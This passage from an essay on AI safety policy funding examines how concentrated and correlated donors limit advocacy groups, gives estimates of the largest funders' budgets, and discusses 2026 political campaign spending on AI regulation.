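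Funders may also be wrong to treat a second group with the same message as redundant. The CeSIA essay cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted voters' attitudes very slightly, by about 0.08 standard deviations. Officials aren't voters, but they too are more likely to take a warning seriously if they hear it several times from independent sources.

Readiness for a crisis is the hardest benefit to judge. Green-Lowe expected Congress to ignore the group's bill in a normal year and hoped that legislators would turn to it after a disaster. On that view, a funder can learn almost nothing about the group's effectiveness from two years without a new law. But an ineffective group could make the same argument, so the funder has to judge whether the bill is well written and whether the right people on the committees would take the group's calls.

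### A few donors with similar worries

AI safety money comes from a small number of sources. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives these best guesses for the five largest:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
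| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

Adding the smaller funders brings the totals to about $550 million and $1.8 billion, although some money is counted twice because funders give through each other. Coefficient's share falls from almost three-quarters to a little over half. But the new money may not help advocates much. The OpenAI Foundation is unlikely to back a campaign for rules that OpenAI opposes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has funded more lobbying groups than the others, but its share of the total falls from about 6 percent to under 2 percent.

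A project's chance of being funded depends on how many donors decide separately, as well as on how much money they have. Suppose five donors each have a 30 percent chance of funding a project. If they decide independently, the project has an 83 percent chance of finding at least one backer. If all five follow the same adviser, the chance falls to 30 percent, even though the donors are just as rich and no more cautious on average.

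Funders' judgments are only partly independent. They often know the same people in Washington and ask them about the same applicants. Refusals also lead to more refusals. When the Center for AI Policy appealed to the public in 2025, one reader warned that a group all the major funders had turned down probably had a problem the funders couldn't discuss. That was a sensible inference, but eight refusals based on the same two conversations would be much weaker evidence than eight based on separate investigations.

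This is why a group can fail for lack of money in a well-funded field. Coefficient's larger budget doesn't help a group that it considers too risky to fund at all. The field's shortage of grantmakers adds to the problem because politically sensitive applicants take longer to investigate.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that the field depends heavily on Coefficient and Good Ventures, and that other donors could correct their blind spots. Good Ventures sometimes declines projects that Coefficient considers outstanding, and some conservative policy groups may not suit it. Policy groups also benefit from donors who share their politics or their country. Coefficient says it can usually offer outside donors projects that are two to five times as cost-effective as the last grants Good Ventures would make. This claim comes from an appeal for new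 donors, but if it is even roughly right, Good Ventures' limits leave a lot of good work for others to fund.

People disagree more about what happens to conservative groups. In a 2024 exchange, lukeprog said that millions of dollars, and maybe tens of millions, were available for right-of-centre work on catastrophic AI risk, but that years of searching had turned up only a few good projects. A critic replied that most outside donors reject Coefficient's suggestions, and that Good Ventures' reluctance discourages founders from working with the political right. Both could be true, since if founders don't apply because they expect a refusal, the funder will see a shortage of good projects.

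Funders have begun to respond. Open Philanthropy hired a political expert in April 2025, and Longview advertised for a specialist in US AI policy two months later. Coefficient has sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts. In 2026, Lightcone Commons opened with about $20 million and planned four grant rounds a year. It adds new judgement about what to fund more than it adds new donors, since some of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and from Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

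### Campaign money in 2026

Political spending on AI rose sharply in 2026. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a social welfare organisation that campaigns for AI safeguards. Williams estimated that the whole field spent that much on direct advocacy in a year. Anthropic's employees could also give up to $5,000 each a year to the company's political committee. On the other side, Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation and whose main funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had $125 million. Meta planned to spend $65 million on electing state officials friendly to AI.

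Safety campaigners were now spending too, though their opponents still heavily outspent them. In October, Hashim and Irwin reported that political committees favouring AI safety were gaining ground while Leading the Future was suffering setbacks. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, has estimated that gifts to politicians and political committees do about five times as much good as gifts to the best social welfare organisations. Nobody seems to have checked this estimate, but it helps explain why some individual donors prefer campaigns.

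Campaign money can make legislators less afraid of the AI industry. A commenter on the CeSIA essay cites Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law and whom the industry openly attacked when he ran for Congress. The commenter says Bores lost by about four points when people had expected him to lose by ten or fifteen. One race can't show whether the attacks backfired, but other candidates will have noticed that Bores wasn't heavily defeated.

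Election campaigns mostly leave behind people in office, not lawyers who can find the loophole in a draft audit requirement or lobbyists whom a Republican committee aide trusts enough to call. The CeSIA essay criticizes large political committees for addressing the general public and rarely reaching the 100 to 1,000 people who shape policy. That is probably too harsh, since legislators watch campaign spending closely, but they can't get answers to their questions about a bill from advertisements. Public First Action could hire people to answer those questions, especially since its $20 million gift from Anthropic reportedly can't be used in the midterms. But someone still has to turn that money into jobs, and employers have to be willing to keep people on after the election.

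Some candidates for advocacy jobs already exist. A British lobbyist with five or six years' experience wrote in 2026 that they had found only one or two AI safety jobs to apply for in six to twelve months of searching. By the doubling test, a willing donor could probably fill many advocacy posts within a year, even though the field offers little training for advocates. The Center for AI Policy's whole team cost $1.6 million a year, 8 percent of Anthropic's gift. A donor who wanted to replace it before the new Congress starts work would have to promise several years' pay, because lobbyists depend on relationships that take longer than one grant to build.
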